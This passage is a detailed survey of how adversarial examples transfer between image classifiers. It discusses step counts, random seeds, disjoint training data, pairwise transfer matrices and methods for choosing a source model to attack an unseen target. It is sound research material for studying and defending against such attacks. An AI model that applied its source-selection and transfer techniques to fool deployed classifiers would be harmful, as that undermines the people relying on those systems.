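All four fool ResNet-50 at least 99.6% of the time, as does I-FGSM. Attacks that almost always succeed on the source model can therefore have transfer rates from 36.5% to 87.8% on this one target. The last three compute several gradients per step, so ten steps of EMI-FGSM take considerably more computation than ten steps of MI-FGSM.

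Momentum attacks should stop at about ten steps. Zhao and colleagues plotted transfer rates against the number of iterations for MI-FGSM and two look-ahead variants. All three converged within ten steps, and further steps sometimes lowered the rate, so momentum seems only to delay overfitting. The same happened with three other source models, and against both a ViT and PubDef, a classifier trained specifically to resist transferred examples. Dong and colleagues' own curve showed MI-FGSM holding steady because it ended at ten steps.

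Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks that randomly transform the image before each gradient computation, by resizing and padding it, shifting it, scaling its pixel values, adding noise, or mixing in another image. These attacks had not converged after a few steps, so the paper uses 50 to make sure that they do. Slower convergence would be expected if the transformations work as intended, because an attack that computes its gradient on a slightly different image at every step has less opportunity to exploit a detail of the source model's loss that exists only at one exact alignment of the pixels.

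The plain attack transfers better with fewer steps, and momentum attacks can transfer less well after about ten, but attacks that use transformations need more. Any fixed number of steps is therefore unfair to some methods, because ten can stop a transformation attack too early and 50 can lower a momentum attack's transfer rate. Zhao and colleagues used ten steps for momentum attacks and 50 for the other iterative attacks, and they recommend publishing the whole curve of transfer rate against number of steps. Wang and colleagues use ten steps for all untargeted iterative attacks, but they add momentum to their transformation attacks by default, which may speed up convergence.

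### Attacks that stop at the source's boundary

Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that fools the source. The best known is the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack. In its untargeted form, it minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\!\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the source's logit for label $i$, $y$ is the true label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term falls as the best wrong label overtakes the true one, but it stops falling once the wrong label leads by $\kappa$, the confidence setting. From then on, only the distance matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack therefore ends just across the source's boundary between two labels. Another model's boundary is rarely in quite the same place, so many of these images haven't crossed it.

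Blerta Lindqvist measured transfer rates on 1,000 random ImageNet images in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*. The denominator of each rate includes only images on which the attack fooled the source model. The PGD attack used a perturbation budget of 8/255, or its approximate equivalent for Inception v3.

| Source → target | C&W, κ = 0 | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 → Inception v3 | 6% | 34% |
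| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 11% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 9% | 36% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 17% | 42% |
| Inception v3 → VGG-19 | 17% | 19% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 12% | 14% |

The C&W perturbations are much smaller. Their largest change to any value averages 2.2/255 on VGG-19 and 1.7/255 on ResNet-50, while PGD uses its full 8/255. Liu and colleagues found the same effect with a different attack, whose low-distortion examples fooled other models only 8% of the time.

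Even the 6% may overstate the transfer. The filter requires only the source, not the target, to classify the clean image correctly. Inception v3 is bound to misclassify some clean images that VGG-19 gets right, and these count as successful transfers. Without Inception v3's error rate on these clean images, one can't tell whether any of the C&W examples transferred from VGG-19.

Raising the confidence setting $\kappa$ increased transfer only slightly, even though it pushes the image further past the source model's decision boundary. With Inception v3 as the source, going from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 100$ raised the transfer rate from 17% to 22% on VGG-19 and from 12% to 17% on ResNet-50. The largest pixel change, averaged over images, grew from about 2.5/255 to 34/255. Changes that large may affect few pixels, so the 34/255 figure doesn't mean that the whole image changed four times as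 much as under PGD.

With VGG-19 or ResNet-50 as the source, $\kappa = 100$ produced no successful examples, so there was no transfer rate to compute. Su and colleagues explain that the range of the logits differs between networks, so a lead of 100 may be easy to reach on one and impossible on another. The same $\kappa$ therefore doesn't mean the same attack strength on two sources. In Su and colleagues' targeted tests, the attack almost never reached $\kappa = 40$ on a small MobileNet, even though that model was among the easiest to fool with small changes.

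In Su and colleagues' untargeted tests, a higher $\kappa$ made C&W examples transfer slightly better, but I-FGSM examples still transferred much better. Raising $\kappa$ can make successful examples transfer better while also causing more attacks to fail. Those failures can lower Su and colleagues' transfer rate because they are counted in its denominator, whereas Lindqvist excludes them.

### What two published rates need in common

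A difference between two transfer rates can be attributed to the attack only if the models, images and denominator are the same. The budgets must also use the same norm and pixel scale, which is easy to get wrong. In Lindqvist's experiments, Inception v3 takes pixel values from −1 to 1, while VGG-19 and ResNet-50 use a range 255 units wide. Lindqvist first ran PGD on Inception v3 with a budget of 8, which is large enough to replace the image with noise, and the other two models misclassified every resulting image. When Lindqvist rescaled the budget to 8/127.5, the rates fell to the 19% and 14% in the table above.

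The number of steps and the step size also matter, unless each attack runs until its transfer rate stops improving. Attacks with similar names can use different methods. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, "PI-FGSM" spreads excess changes to neighbouring pixels, while "PI" in Zhao and colleagues is a momentum attack that looks ahead using the last gradient.

Two papers may report different transfer rates even when all their attack settings match. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both ran MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 for ten steps at 16/255 and tested the resulting images on Inception v3. Wang and colleagues report an error of 37.4%, and Zhao and colleagues report 55.8%. Errors on clean images can't explain the higher figure, because Zhao and colleagues kept only images that Inception v3 classifies correctly. The two papers used different images and prepared them differently, and their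 copies of ResNet-50 or Inception v3 may come from different training runs.

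## Experiments that vary only the random seed or the training data

Two training runs of one architecture with the same settings end with different weights if their random seeds differ. The seed, a number that initializes the random-number generator, determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. In many training recipes, it also determines how images are cropped and which units are switched off (dropout). The two copies of Inception v3 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, for example, had different starting weights and were trained on the images in different orders.

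Testing one model's adversarial examples on a second model that differs only in its random seed is the smallest departure from a white-box attack. Researchers can make the models differ more by also training them on different images, from separate parts of one dataset or from separately collected datasets.

### A new seed on the same data

Mahmood and colleagues tested second copies of eight networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The perturbation budget was about 8/255. Each transfer rate was measured on 1,000 images that both copies classify correctly before perturbation.

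Mahmood and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM and reported the highest of the three rates, which was between 85.7% and 100.0% on CIFAR-10 and between 70.8% and 100.0% on CIFAR-100. Six of the eight networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset, and these six have the highest rates. If both copies started from the same pretrained weights, they weren't fully independent, but Mahmood and colleagues don't state whether this was the case.

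The other two networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-164, had no such pretraining, so they give a cleaner measurement. The table shows how often examples made on one copy of a network fool the other copy.

| Network and dataset | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 58.1% | 72.0% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 52.9% | 67.5% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 48.8% | 70.8% |
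| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 60.6% | 79.2% |

In white-box tests, PGD and MI-FGSM fool these networks at least 99% of the time. PGD's success rate therefore falls by 28 to 51 percentage points when only the seed changes and the architecture and training data stay the same. The comparison is slightly uneven because the white-box tests used 20 steps and the transfer tests used ten. For the six pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, PGD's success rate falls by at most 9 points, as one would expect if their copies shared pretrained weights.

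This is good evidence that plain iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the source model. The copies differ only in their weights, so anything PGD exploits on one copy that doesn't work on the other must depend on those weights. MI-FGSM recovers 14 to 22 points of the lost transfer rate, though some of that may come from its making larger changes to the image within the same perturbation budget.

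### When two copies make the same mistake

An untargeted transfer rate counts any wrong label, so it doesn't distinguish a target model that repeats the source model's mistake from one that makes a different one. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) separated the two cases in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. If the source labels an altered image of a cat as a dog, the target can still label it a cat (unfooled), also label it a dog (a "same mistake") or label it something else, such as a frog (a "different mistake"). The denominator includes only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the source after it.

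Each architecture was trained three times, twice from the same initial weights and once from different ones. The first two runs differ only in the order of the images and in dropout. Earlier versions of the source model, saved during its training, also served as targets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and STL-10 (96-by-96-pixel colour photographs), each with ten classes.

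Most of the fooled targets gave the same wrong label as the source. If their wrong labels were drawn at random from the nine possible, only one in nine would match. The rate of these matching mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the total transfer rate, but a high correlation is expected because matching mistakes make up most of the total.

Even nearly identical models can misclassify the same adversarial example in different ways. On STL-10, a one-step targeted attack led two models with the same architecture and initial weights to different wrong labels about 20% of the time. With larger perturbations, the models more often chose the same wrong label, but the share of examples given different wrong labels stayed level or grew.

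Attacks that stop at the source model's decision boundary did much worse. In the supplement to the conference version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which both seek the smallest change that alters the classification, hardly transferred on CIFAR-10. Their examples failed even against the source model's own checkpoint from epoch 80 of 100, because the boundary moved enough in the last 20 epochs.

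The usual explanation for shared mistakes is that separate models learn the same patterns from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features" (patterns that predict the label well but that people can't interpret and a tiny change to the image can alter). A second copy of a model trained on the same data would probably learn many of the same patterns.

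Waseda and colleagues extended this idea to cases where two models make different mistakes. An altered image of a cat may contain some patterns of a dog and some of a frog, and two copies of a network may weigh these differently. To test this, they used the gradients of two copies of ResNet-18 to alter each image so that each copy would predict its own randomly chosen label. On CIFAR-10, both copies predicted their assigned labels for 92.0% of the images, even though they had the same initial weights.

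A new ResNet-18 trained only on these altered images, with the first copy's wrong labels, classified 50.1% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One trained with the second copy's wrong labels got 59.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the same altered images must have contained useful patterns of both classes. But when the attacked copies were VGG-16 networks, a new ResNet-18 learned almost nothing from one of the two sets of labels (11.0%).

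The supplement also gives a mathematical example of two equally accurate models that react differently to the same change. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each of 1,000 features is a normal variable with mean $0.11y$ and variance 1. Classifier A uses feature weights proportional to 1, 2, …, 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both predict the sign of the weighted sum, and both are right more than 99% of the time.

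Shifting the first 500 features by 0.22 against the label changes the sign of their means. Classifier A gives these features little weight and is still right more than 90% of the time, while classifier B relies on them and is right less than 10% of the time. A change that fools only one of the classifiers can therefore exist, but FGSM would not find it. Because all the weights are positive, FGSM would shift all 1,000 features in the same direction for both classifiers and fool both.

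Some adversarial examples may not use shared patterns at all. Waseda and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran and colleagues, who made examples that fool one model but not a second with the same architecture and training data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use patterns in the data "adversarial bugs". An example can also fail on a second copy of a model because it uses a shared pattern too weakly, so the share of examples that fail doesn't measure the share that are bugs. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 28% of PGD examples and 14% of MI-FGSM examples fail on a second copy, so the failure rate depends on the attack as well as on the models.

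### Disjoint parts of one dataset

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three fully connected networks. They trained two networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, one on each half. They trained the third, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on the first half. All three misclassified about 2% of the clean test images.

They altered test images just enough to fool the source model, which took a distortion of about 0.06. They then scaled the same changes up to 0.1 and tested again. Each cell gives the target model's error on all the altered images before and after scaling.

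| Source ↓ / Target → | 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-100, first half | – | 26.2% → 98% | 5.9% → 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 6.25% → 96% | – | 5.1% → 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 8.2% → 27% | 8.2% → 50% | – |
| Random noise of equal size | 2.2% → 2.6% | 2.6% → 2.8% | 2.4% → 2.7% |

Before the enlargement, transfer between the halves is only a few percentage points above the effect of noise. If these rates come from about 256 images, as those for the six classifiers do, the smaller rates have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so some of the gaps in the table may be due to chance.

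The enlarged changes give a much clearer result. When two networks have different layer sizes but were trained on the same half of the data, examples made for one fool the other 97% of the time on average. The average is 35% for networks with the same layer sizes trained on different halves, and 36% when both differ, so layer sizes make no visible difference once the training data differ. Szegedy and colleagues didn't train a second network of the same size on the same half, but its rate could not be much higher than 97%.

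The three networks have similar architectures, since all are fully connected with two hidden layers. But the comparison shows that the training sample can matter more than the layer sizes, at least for networks this simple.

Papernot and colleagues ran a wider version of the experiment before comparing their five learning methods with one another. They split 50,000 MNIST images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model per set with each method, 25 models in all. For each model, they made 10,000 adversarial examples from the test set and measured how many the other four models trained with the same method misclassified. They tuned the attacks until each model misclassified nearly all of its own examples, which for FGSM meant a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255.

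| Learning method | Transfer between models trained on disjoint sets |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Above 94% for every pair |
| Neural network | At least 49% for every pair |
| Linear SVM, decision tree, nearest neighbour | Clearly weaker, with most examples much more effective on their own source |

The seed has almost no influence on logistic regression. Its loss has no separate local minima, so full training leads to nearly the same weights from any start. The rate above 94% therefore almost entirely reflects the change in training data. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions that learned to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST. Their weights look alike, so an attack computed for one is nearly the same as an attack computed for the other.

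Adversarial examples transferred poorly even between two SVMs, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the SVM's wide margin between classes protects it, and that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers benefit from having no gradient. The SVM result may also be due to a weaker attack. Papernot and colleagues ran the SVM attack at a strength of 1.5, but they later needed a strength of 5 to match the average change that FGSM makes at 0.25. The SVM's examples were therefore altered much less than those for logistic regression.

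The attack on a decision tree changes only pixels that the tree tests, so it has no effect on a tree that learned from other images and tests other pixels. A low transfer rate between trees may therefore be due more to the attack's narrowness than to the trees' robustness.

Attack strength probably also explains why the neural networks here reach at least 49%, while those of Szegedy and colleagues started at 6% to 8%. An FGSM budget of 0.3 allows far larger changes than a distortion of 0.06. The networks of Papernot and colleagues also differ in being convolutional and in having a third as many training images, so the two experiments don't give a single figure for how much training on disjoint data reduces transfer.

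### Images collected separately

Two halves of MNIST are random samples of the same collection, but an attacker who gathers images independently may get different kinds of pictures for the same classes. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, simulated this by collecting one set of images through Bing and another through Google for each of three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. They removed duplicates and wrong images by the same procedure and kept 10,000 pictures per set.

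The experiment used 72 models, made by fine-tuning AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each dataset at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. Seven attacks produced 300 adversarial images per model, using only images that the source model classified correctly. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target model misclassifies. The attacks could be strong, with budgets of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

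On the task of telling men from women, TI-FGSM, an attack designed to survive small shifts of the image, succeeded close to 100% of the time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions. These are probably the four in which the architectures match, since every attack worked better there. Two of those four pair a Bing model with a Google model, so a different image source seems to have done little to stop the strongest attack. By contrast, Alecci and colleagues write that a different architecture made most attacks "almost unsuccessful".

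Shared initial weights may also explain the high rates. Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on other images, so two VGG-11 models probably began with the same weights even if their later data came from different search engines. Adversarial examples could transfer less often between models trained from scratch on the same two collections.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that a mismatch of image sources can reduce transfer, but their test for this compares attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison can't show how a mismatch affects transfer. It does suggest that Google models were easier targets on the men-and-women task. These models also made more mistakes on clean images, and those mistakes count as successful attacks because only the source model has to classify the clean image correctly.

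Alecci and colleagues trained one model per combination of settings, so in their fully matched case the source and target are the same model and the attack is white-box. A second model trained on the same images with a new seed would be a better baseline. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to detectors of manipulated images, with balanced classes, and also treats the fully matched case as white-box.

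Class balance had a large effect, which differed between the two classes. Attacks on images of the rarer class always succeeded against models trained on a 20/80 split, whatever the balance of the source's training data. Making these models mistake the common class for the rare one was extremely difficult. A model trained on four times as many dogs as cats is presumably biased towards "dog", so a small perturbation is enough to make it classify a cat as a dog.

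This doesn't show up in the average over both classes. Alecci and colleagues also created the imbalance by discarding images of the rarer class, which shrank the training set from 7,000 images to 4,375, so their experiment can't fully separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data.

### Judging a change of architecture

Transfer between copies of a network trained with different seeds shows how much an attack's success rate drops when only the weights change. Any comparison of two architectures includes this drop too, because two different networks can't have the same weights. A 70% transfer rate between architectures would suggest a large architectural effect if copies of the same network reach 95%, but no effect if they also reach 70%. Using white-box success as the baseline would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the architecture.

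One network can also be a stronger source or an easier target than another, and a single pair of rates mixes this with the effect of matching architectures. With a second copy of each network, most of it cancels out. Let $t_{AA'}$ be the transfer rate from one copy of network A to another, and $t_{AB}$ the rate from A to B. The advantage of a matching architecture is then

$$\Delta = \frac{t_{AA'} + t_{BB'}}{2} - \frac{t_{AB} + t_{BA}}{2}$$

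Each network appears once as a source and once as a target on each side of the minus sign. If source strength and target weakness have additive effects on the transfer rate, they cancel out of $\Delta$. This works less well near the extremes, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

Applied to the ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 of Mahmood and colleagues, the formula gives the following:

| Dataset and attack | Same network, new seed | Different depth | Δ, in points |
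| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 55.5% | 56.0% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 69.8% | 71.3% | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 85.8% | 85.4% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 64.4% | 61.6% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 54.7% | 49.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, MI-FGSM | 75.0% | 71.7% | 3.3 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly tripling the depth reduces transfer no more than changing the seed does. On CIFAR-100, it may reduce transfer by a further 3 to 5 points. The raw CIFAR-100 rates would be misleading because ResNet-164 is the stronger source. Under MI-FGSM, its examples fool ResNet-56 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for examples from another ResNet-56.

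Transfer rates can differ far more between network families. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on ResNet-56 fool its own copy 85.9% of the time but fool the three pure ViTs at most 9.0% of the time. The ViTs' pretraining may account for part of that gap.

The choice of images alone gives each Δ a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points. Variation between training runs adds to this, and one extra copy of each network isn't enough to measure that variation. Five copies of each would give 20 source-target pairs within each architecture and 50 between the two. Papernot and colleagues had 20 such pairs for each learning method, but their models also differed in training data.

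## Surveys of many pretrained classifiers: pairwise transfer matrices

Training several copies of every network takes a lot of compute, so the largest comparisons use published pretrained models, usually one copy of each. A set of $k$ models has $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of different models, so 18 models give 306 transfer rates and 48 give 2,256.

### Eighteen networks from 2012 to 2017

Su and colleagues collected 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families (AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet), with 0.5 million to 144 million parameters and accuracies of 41.5% to 82.7%. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD-L1, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's that also penalizes the sum of all pixel changes. For each source model, the attacks started from the same 1,000 random validation images, minus those the model misclassified. Each cell in the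 matrix gives the share of all the source's adversarial images that the target misclassifies.

Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transfer very well to all the other models, while examples made on other families mostly transfer only within the same family. Under I-FGSM, the rates between different depths of VGG, of ResNet and of DenseNet are close to 100%, but rates to other architectures can be much lower. These near-100% rates were measured with a perturbation budget of about 77/255, so they don't show how often examples would transfer within a family under a smaller budget.

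The matrix is also asymmetric for some pairs. VGG-16's examples transfer very well to Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's examples transfer poorly to the VGG networks. Su and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that VGG is a good source because its plain stack of convolutions is the core of all the other networks.

Some of the other asymmetries probably come from clean error, because only the source has to classify the clean image correctly. NASNet is right on 82.7% of ImageNet validation images and the smallest MobileNet on 41.5%. When NASNet is the source, the MobileNet would misclassify at least about half of the starting images before any attack, even if every image it gets right is one that NASNet also gets right. When the MobileNet is the source, the starting images are the ones it classifies correctly, and NASNet probably gets nearly all of them right. The two cells could therefore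 differ by about 50 percentage points under an attack that does nothing. Clean error can't explain the gap between VGG-16 and Inception-v2, because their accuracies are close (71.5% and 73.9%).

The models also take images of different sizes. Su and colleagues cropped adversarial images for targets with smaller inputs and added a white border for targets with larger ones, because resizing can weaken the attack.

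### Rows, columns and blocks

A high rate in a transfer matrix can have three causes, and each leaves its own pattern. With sources in the rows, a strong source gives a high row and a weak target gives a high column. A group of models that fool each other more than their rows and columns would predict gives a block. One way to write this is

$$t_{ij} = m + r_i + c_j + b_{ij}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the transfer rate from model $i$ to model $j$, $m$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is the strength of the source, $c_j$ is the weakness of the target, and $b_{ij}$ is whatever is particular to the pair.

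The five-network matrix of Liu and colleagues contains all three. GoogLeNet's column is high because examples from each of the other four networks fool it more often than any other target. Its row is low because its own examples fool the three ResNets at most 66% of the time, while examples from every other source fool them at least 77% of the time.

A block is harder to see, because a strong source next to a weak target also produces a high cell. Comparing two sources on the same two targets removes $m$, $r$ and $c$:

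| Source ↓ / Target → | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 81% | 62% | 19 points |
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 87% | −6 points |

If only source strength and target weakness mattered, the two differences would be equal. They are 25 points apart, with a standard error of about 8 points if the four rates vary independently. Repeating the calculation for each ordered pair of ResNets gives gaps of 15 to 25 points, so the pairing of source and target matters. But these gaps could mean either that the ResNets are unusually close to each other or that GoogLeNet is unusually close to VGG-16, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a ResNet is not necessarily the best source for another ResNet.

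Su and colleagues' asymmetric pair, VGG-16 and Inception-v2, is easier to interpret. Similarity between the two models should raise the transfer rate in both directions, so a large gap between the directions suggests a difference in how strong they are as sources or how vulnerable they are as targets. Source strength is the more likely explanation because VGG-16's adversarial examples also transfer at high rates to all the other targets.

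Su and colleagues propose identifying a hidden model's architecture by sending it adversarial examples made on each family and seeing which ones fool it. Success with a DenseNet's examples would be informative because they seldom fool other families, but success with VGG's would be very weak evidence of the model's architecture because they often fool other families too.

### A score based on distance instead of a budget

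Raw success rates have another weakness as a measure of how well two models match. As in Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of digit classifiers, a source that is hard to fool may get high rates just because the attack makes larger changes. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, therefore built a score that uses the direction of the change and discards its size. They compute it for a source $s$ and a target $t$ as follows:

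1. Run the attack on the source and keep only the direction in which it moves the image.
2. Move the original image along that direction until the target first gives a wrong label, and record the distortion as an RMSD on a scale from 0 to 255.
3. Do this for 100 images and plot the share that fool the target against the distortion allowed.
4. Plot the same curve for white-box attacks on the target itself, keeping the smallest distortion that any of four attacks finds for each image.
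5. Plot it again for query attacks, which see only the labels that the target returns. Three such attacks get 2,000 queries each, and the smallest distortion again counts.
6. Divide the area between the transfer curve and the query curve by the area between the white-box curve and the query curve.

The areas reduce to differences between average distortions, so the score is

$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{s,t}}{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{white}}}$$

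where $\bar d$ is the average distortion over the images. A score of 1 means that the transfer attack needs no more distortion than a white-box attack, and 0 means that it needs as much as a query attack. The score has no lower limit.

White-box attacks fool the small CoaT-Lite network on half the images within a distortion of 0.19, while query attacks require 9.7. If these medians were also the averages, a transfer attack that required an average distortion of 5 would score 0.49, and one that required 20 would score −1.08.

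The success rate at a fixed distortion limit is a single point on each source's curve, so the ranking of two sources can depend on the limit chosen. Suppose one source's examples fool the target at a distortion of 5 on half the images and 60 on the rest, while a second source's examples need a distortion of 12 on every image. At a limit of 10, the first source succeeds on 50% of the images and the second on none. At a limit of 15, the rates are 50% and 100%. The score depends on the average distortions, 32.5 and 12, so it ranks the second source higher.

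A few very difficult images can dominate an average. In one example from Maho and colleagues, an attack on DPN-92 with a picture of a tram needs a distortion of 6.9 from the best source and 128.7 from the worst. With the CoaT-Lite figures above, one such image in a hundred would lower the score by almost 0.13.

The score also depends on the attacker finding the exact point where the target's label changes. In practice this takes a few queries to the target, so the score describes a more capable attacker than one who sends a single finished image. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that the field still needs consistent and fair ways to compare transferability.

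### Patterns among 48 models

Maho and colleagues applied the score to 48 ImageNet models from 15 families, most with three models each. All 48 classify the 100 test images correctly, so mistakes on unaltered images don't affect the results, but the images must be fairly easy. They tested every pairing, including each model with itself, which gave 2,304 evaluations for each of three attacks. The attacks were DI, the random-resizing attack; TAIG, which combines gradients along a path of altered images; and DWP, which attacks several versions of the source model, each with some weights removed.

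Under DI, more of the scores are negative than positive. The matrix has all three patterns:

| Pattern | Models | Result under DI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High row | PiT-small-dist | Transfers well to any target |
| Low row | DPN-68b | Always a bad source |
| High column | ResNet family | Fairly easy targets |
| Low column | PiT-light, ConViT-tiny | Difficult targets |
| Block | MobileNetV2, ReXNet | Scores close to 0.7 |

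The most difficult target of all is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is also an exception to its family's high columns.

Related models form blocks along the diagonal, but family membership does not reliably predict individual cells. Examples made on EfficientNet-B0 transfer better to MixNet-large than those made on MixNet-medium. ConViT's examples transfer exceptionally well to Twins, although the two architectures are very different. Each cell also averages over images that behave differently. Even when one of many sources is clearly the best overall, another source does better on about 40% of the images.

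Maho and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a source, which gives some idea of how much the rows and blocks matter. They excluded sources from the target's own family. One method picks the source whose predictions on 200 ordinary images are most similar to the target's. Another doesn't query the target at all. For each image, it picks the source whose adversarial example fools the other available models with the least distortion. The table gives the average score for each attack.

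| How the attacker picks the source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Similar predictions to the target | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Example works well on other models | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Both criteria combined | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

When the source is outside the target's family, knowing how widely an example transfers helps an attacker more than knowing how closely the source resembles the target. The comparison isn't quite even, because the similarity method uses one source for all images, while the other method can switch sources between images. But once an attacker knows how widely each example transfers, also using similarity to the target gains at most 0.03.

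The methods rank in the same order for all three attacks. Maho and colleagues found that the three full matrices also have a similar structure, with the same models reaching high scores, although DWP's scores are lower overall.

This stability arises partly because the score ignores the size of the perturbation, and the direction an attack finds hardly depends on its budget. Maho and colleagues tried different budgets and got similar success rates at equal distortion. They also found that, for a given source and target, an image that needs a large distortion under one attack usually needs a large one under the others. Part of the agreement is built into the score, because all three matrices use the same white-box and query curves for each target. If a target's query curve is unusually high or low, its column will stand out in all three. These curves don't depend on the source, so they can't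 explain why the same rows are high.

### Sixty-nine models of similar accuracy

Public models vary widely in accuracy, so a third survey, *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022), used 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. It left out models trained on extra data, models with very small or large inputs, and models trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs.

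They wanted to measure how similar two networks are, and used transfer in both directions as the measure. They attacked both models with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, on those of 5,000 validation images that both classify correctly. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the natural logarithm of the average of the two transfer rates, in percent:

$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\!\left(\frac{t_{AB} + t_{BA}}{2}\right)$$

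If the average is near zero, a small constant replaces it. Two models that always fool each other score $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The average score over the 69 models is 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. The 15% figure is a geometric mean, so the ordinary average rate must be at least as high.

A pair of models with transfer rates of 80% in one direction and 20% in the other gets the same score as a pair with 50% in both. The score also can't distinguish a model whose adversarial examples fool many others from one that is easily fooled by theirs, because either would look similar to every other model. The matrix is therefore useful mainly for finding blocks of similar models.

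To find them, Hwang and colleagues used spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links between models and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak ones outside. Their version scales each link by the models' total link strength, which partly discounts models that are similar to everything. They set the number of groups to ten in advance. Four of the groups show what the method brings together:

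| Some members of the group | What most of the group have in common |
| --- | --- |
| ViT-S, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ConViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | First layer reads separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels |
| Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, CoaT-Lite-small, ConvNeXt-T | First layer reads separate patches of 4 by 4 pixels |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, Wide ResNet-50, DPN-107 | First layer uses overlapping filters of 7 by 7 pixels |
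| EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL, ReXNet, RegNetY-32 | Designed by automated architecture search |

The groups don't exactly match the usual architecture families. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network but is grouped with transformers that have the same kind of first layer. ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S are grouped with the plain ViTs, though they have neither convolutional blocks nor ordinary attention. The fourth group may explain one of Maho and colleagues' exceptions, since adversarial examples also transfer well here between EfficientNet and MixNet, which belong to different families. The clustering doesn't explain the other exception, ConViT and Twins, because they fall into separate groups.

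The blocks are less distinct than the list of groups suggests. Hwang and colleagues describe the pattern in the matrix of raw scores as weak. It looks much clearer in their plot of the distances used for clustering, but sorting models by assigned group would produce some blocks in such a plot even if the groups were poorly separated.

Sampling error is too small to explain the weak blocks. Across ten sets of 5,000 images, the average transfer rates for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points. The scores also depend little on the attack. Among eight of the models, the PGD scores had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks.

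### Why a block doesn't identify its cause

Public models differ in many ways, including architecture, accuracy, size, training recipe, input size and release date. Models from the same family tend to match on several of these. For example, Su and colleagues take the accuracies of all three DenseNets from one public code repository and those of almost all the other models from another. The DenseNets therefore probably share training code and settings as well as an architecture, and either similarity could explain why adversarial examples transfer so well between them.

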